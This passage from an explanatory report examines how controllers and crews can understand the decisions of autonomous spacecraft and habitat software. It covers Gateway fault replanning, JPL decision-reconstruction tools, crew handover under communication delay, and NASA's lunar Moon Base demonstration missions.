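*Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management*, by Aaseng, Do and colleagues, describes a later prototype for Gateway that separates a fault, such as a broken controller card, from its impact, which depends on what else still works. In their example, the main engine has two independent control paths. If one fails, the software reports a loss of redundancy, and the planned burn can go ahead. If both fail, it reports a loss of capability and switches to the backup engines.

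Switching to the backup engines lengthens the burn from four minutes to an hour, so the software has to move later tasks and may drop a data transmission. A controller who returned after the burn and saw only the new schedule might wonder why the transmission was missing. With the chain of fault, impact and changed plan, the controller could see why.

The prototype detected the faults and replanned in every failure scenario that Aaseng and colleagues tried. But the scenarios all concerned this one burn, with four possible faults, and the developers used a model in which the sensors could always identify the fault. They left ambiguous diagnoses and backup engine failures for later work.

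### Reconstructing the software's decisions

When controllers send a spacecraft a fixed list of commands, they know what it should have done and can check whether it did. Onboard software that can change its own plan may have many acceptable courses of action, so controllers may not know which one to check for.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used an imaginary probe to Neptune and its moon Triton to study what ground teams would need to know about an autonomous spacecraft. In *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Vaquero and colleagues conclude that a team must know the goals it gave the spacecraft, the range of outcomes it expected, what the software did, and the software's estimate of the state of the spacecraft and its surroundings when it made each decision. The last is the hardest to obtain, because sending every image or sensor value that influenced a decision would use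 bandwidth that scientists need.

The researchers proposed filling the gaps with estimates. Before sending a set of goals, the team would run thousands of simulations with different delays, faults and discoveries. Once data arrived, it would pick the simulations that most resembled them. Other software would estimate values that the spacecraft had not sent and compare possible explanations. For instance, if the probe reported no gas plumes on Triton, there might be none, or its detector might be set wrongly.

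Six people, two from the research team and four who worked on spaceflight projects, tried mock-ups of these tools over three days. They planned observations of a plume and then examined the results, without knowing that the researchers had added a camera reset that made the probe lose some of its images. A facilitator operated the mock-ups for them.

The participants generally completed their tasks. They mostly used the timeline and seldom used the diagram of linked tasks, although the researchers thought the diagram might matter more for complicated plans. One engineer liked looking through the simulated outcomes before the full data arrived to get a sense of what the planner had chosen. That could save time, but the simulations, like DCI's event definitions, cover only what somebody thought to specify.

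In a later summary, *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft*, Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) state that operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions". The evidence for this is thin because the study was small and qualitative, and operators can be confident in a wrong interpretation. A stronger test would give some teams the tools and others ordinary data displays, hide several faults, and count how many each team explained correctly.

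The 2023 paper also points out that a planner can hide failing equipment by working around it, a problem that applies directly to habitats. If an empty habitat's battery lost a third of its capacity, for example, the planner could move heavy loads to the hours of sunlight and still finish every task. Controllers who checked only for completed tasks would see months of success and discover the shortage only when a crew arrived and needed power at night. Controllers therefore need to know how much the software is compensating to keep the habitat running normally.

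Castano and colleagues recommend a new role, the autonomy engineer, who understands both ordinary operations and the onboard planner and can explain one in terms of the other. The Coordinator at Johnson had done something similar. By 2023 a working prototype of one tool, which reconstructs the plan the spacecraft carried out, was being tested, and the team was still integrating its tools into mission systems.

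### Crews that arrive without having watched

Before a crew returns to an empty ship, the software has to bring nearly all the ship's systems back to full operation and check that the air is safe. The crew then takes over from the software, with no outgoing controller there to brief them. Controllers on Earth could send a recorded briefing, but near Mars the reply to a question could take 40 minutes.

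NASA has tested how crews and controllers cope with such delays in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up on Earth. Frank describes simulated missions with delays of up to 300 seconds, including equipment failures and medical emergencies. Both groups' workload generally rose with the delay, and planning and fault management tools reduced it. McCann and colleagues report that controllers using existing tools under long delays often rated their workload "unacceptable without improvement". The simulations had a crew aboard throughout, so they don't show how well people would understand a habitat after months away from it.

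A seven-month trial on the space station came closer to routine use. Astronauts used new software 22 times to manage a water quality analyzer and some laptops, making decisions that ground staff normally make. The software could detect 70 faults in the analyzer, and crew and software together had an 88 percent success rate in managing it. This is the best evidence here from real hardware in space, but the combined score doesn't show how often the astronauts corrected the software or the software misled them.

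They were also managing two fairly simple systems. Vera puts the station's current ground team at about 70 flight controllers across three daily shifts, with about 660 years of combined console experience. More than 30 engineers support them from another room. A Mars crew would be small and could not get their advice in time to deal with an urgent fault.

Vera's 2025 plan for "Earth-independent operations" divides the work by urgency. Onboard systems would do as much as they safely could, the crew would help with urgent problems the automation could not solve, and people on Earth would handle everything else. Astronauts would make repairs, report observations and suggest possible explanations. They would also need a way to stop the automation from acting.

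Much of this technology is still missing. Vera lists gaps in onboard data analysis, in combining the results of statistical and rule-based AI, and in letting a crew work through a diagnosis with the software. Existing response procedures are only "one failure deep", so a crew facing two faults at once might have no written procedure to follow. Vera's list of methods includes physical models, rule-based AI and machine learning, but not language models, which could draft an account of the empty months for an arriving crew. Testers would need to check the draft against the full event record, because a crew that had not been watching would be unlikely to notice an omission.

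### Gateway's end and the Moon Base

Gateway never flew, though it would have been the obvious place to try these ideas. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) reports that in April 2026 NASA ordered Northrop Grumman to stop work on the station's main habitation module. The module had widespread corrosion, and NASA's inspector general estimated that the station could not have begun operating before 2032.

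NASA plans to assemble an outpost near the lunar South Pole through crewed and uncrewed missions (Baird, 2026, *Moon Base*). ABC News' *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026) gives 2032 as the target for a permanent human presence. Until then, equipment at the site will presumably be unattended for long periods. The plan was still at an early stage in October 2026, when it opened the discussion at a two-day meeting on lunar surface work, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Outlines Moon Base Objectives, Challenges* (2026).

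Some of Gateway's technology will go into three Lunar Infrastructure Demo missions, which NASA announced in August 2026. The missions are meant to test power, temperature control, communications and autonomy through the lunar night, at a site where temperatures range from −334 to 130 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA has not given launch dates, but says the missions will begin during a programme phase that runs into 2029.

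A signal reaches the Moon in little more than a second, so controllers of a lunar habitat will have far less trouble with D than controllers of a Mars ship. They could still lose hours to U if they have been doing other work and can't identify the fault from the data. The demonstration missions could measure this with little effort by recording when each fault began, when a person first knew of it, and when somebody correctly identified the cause.
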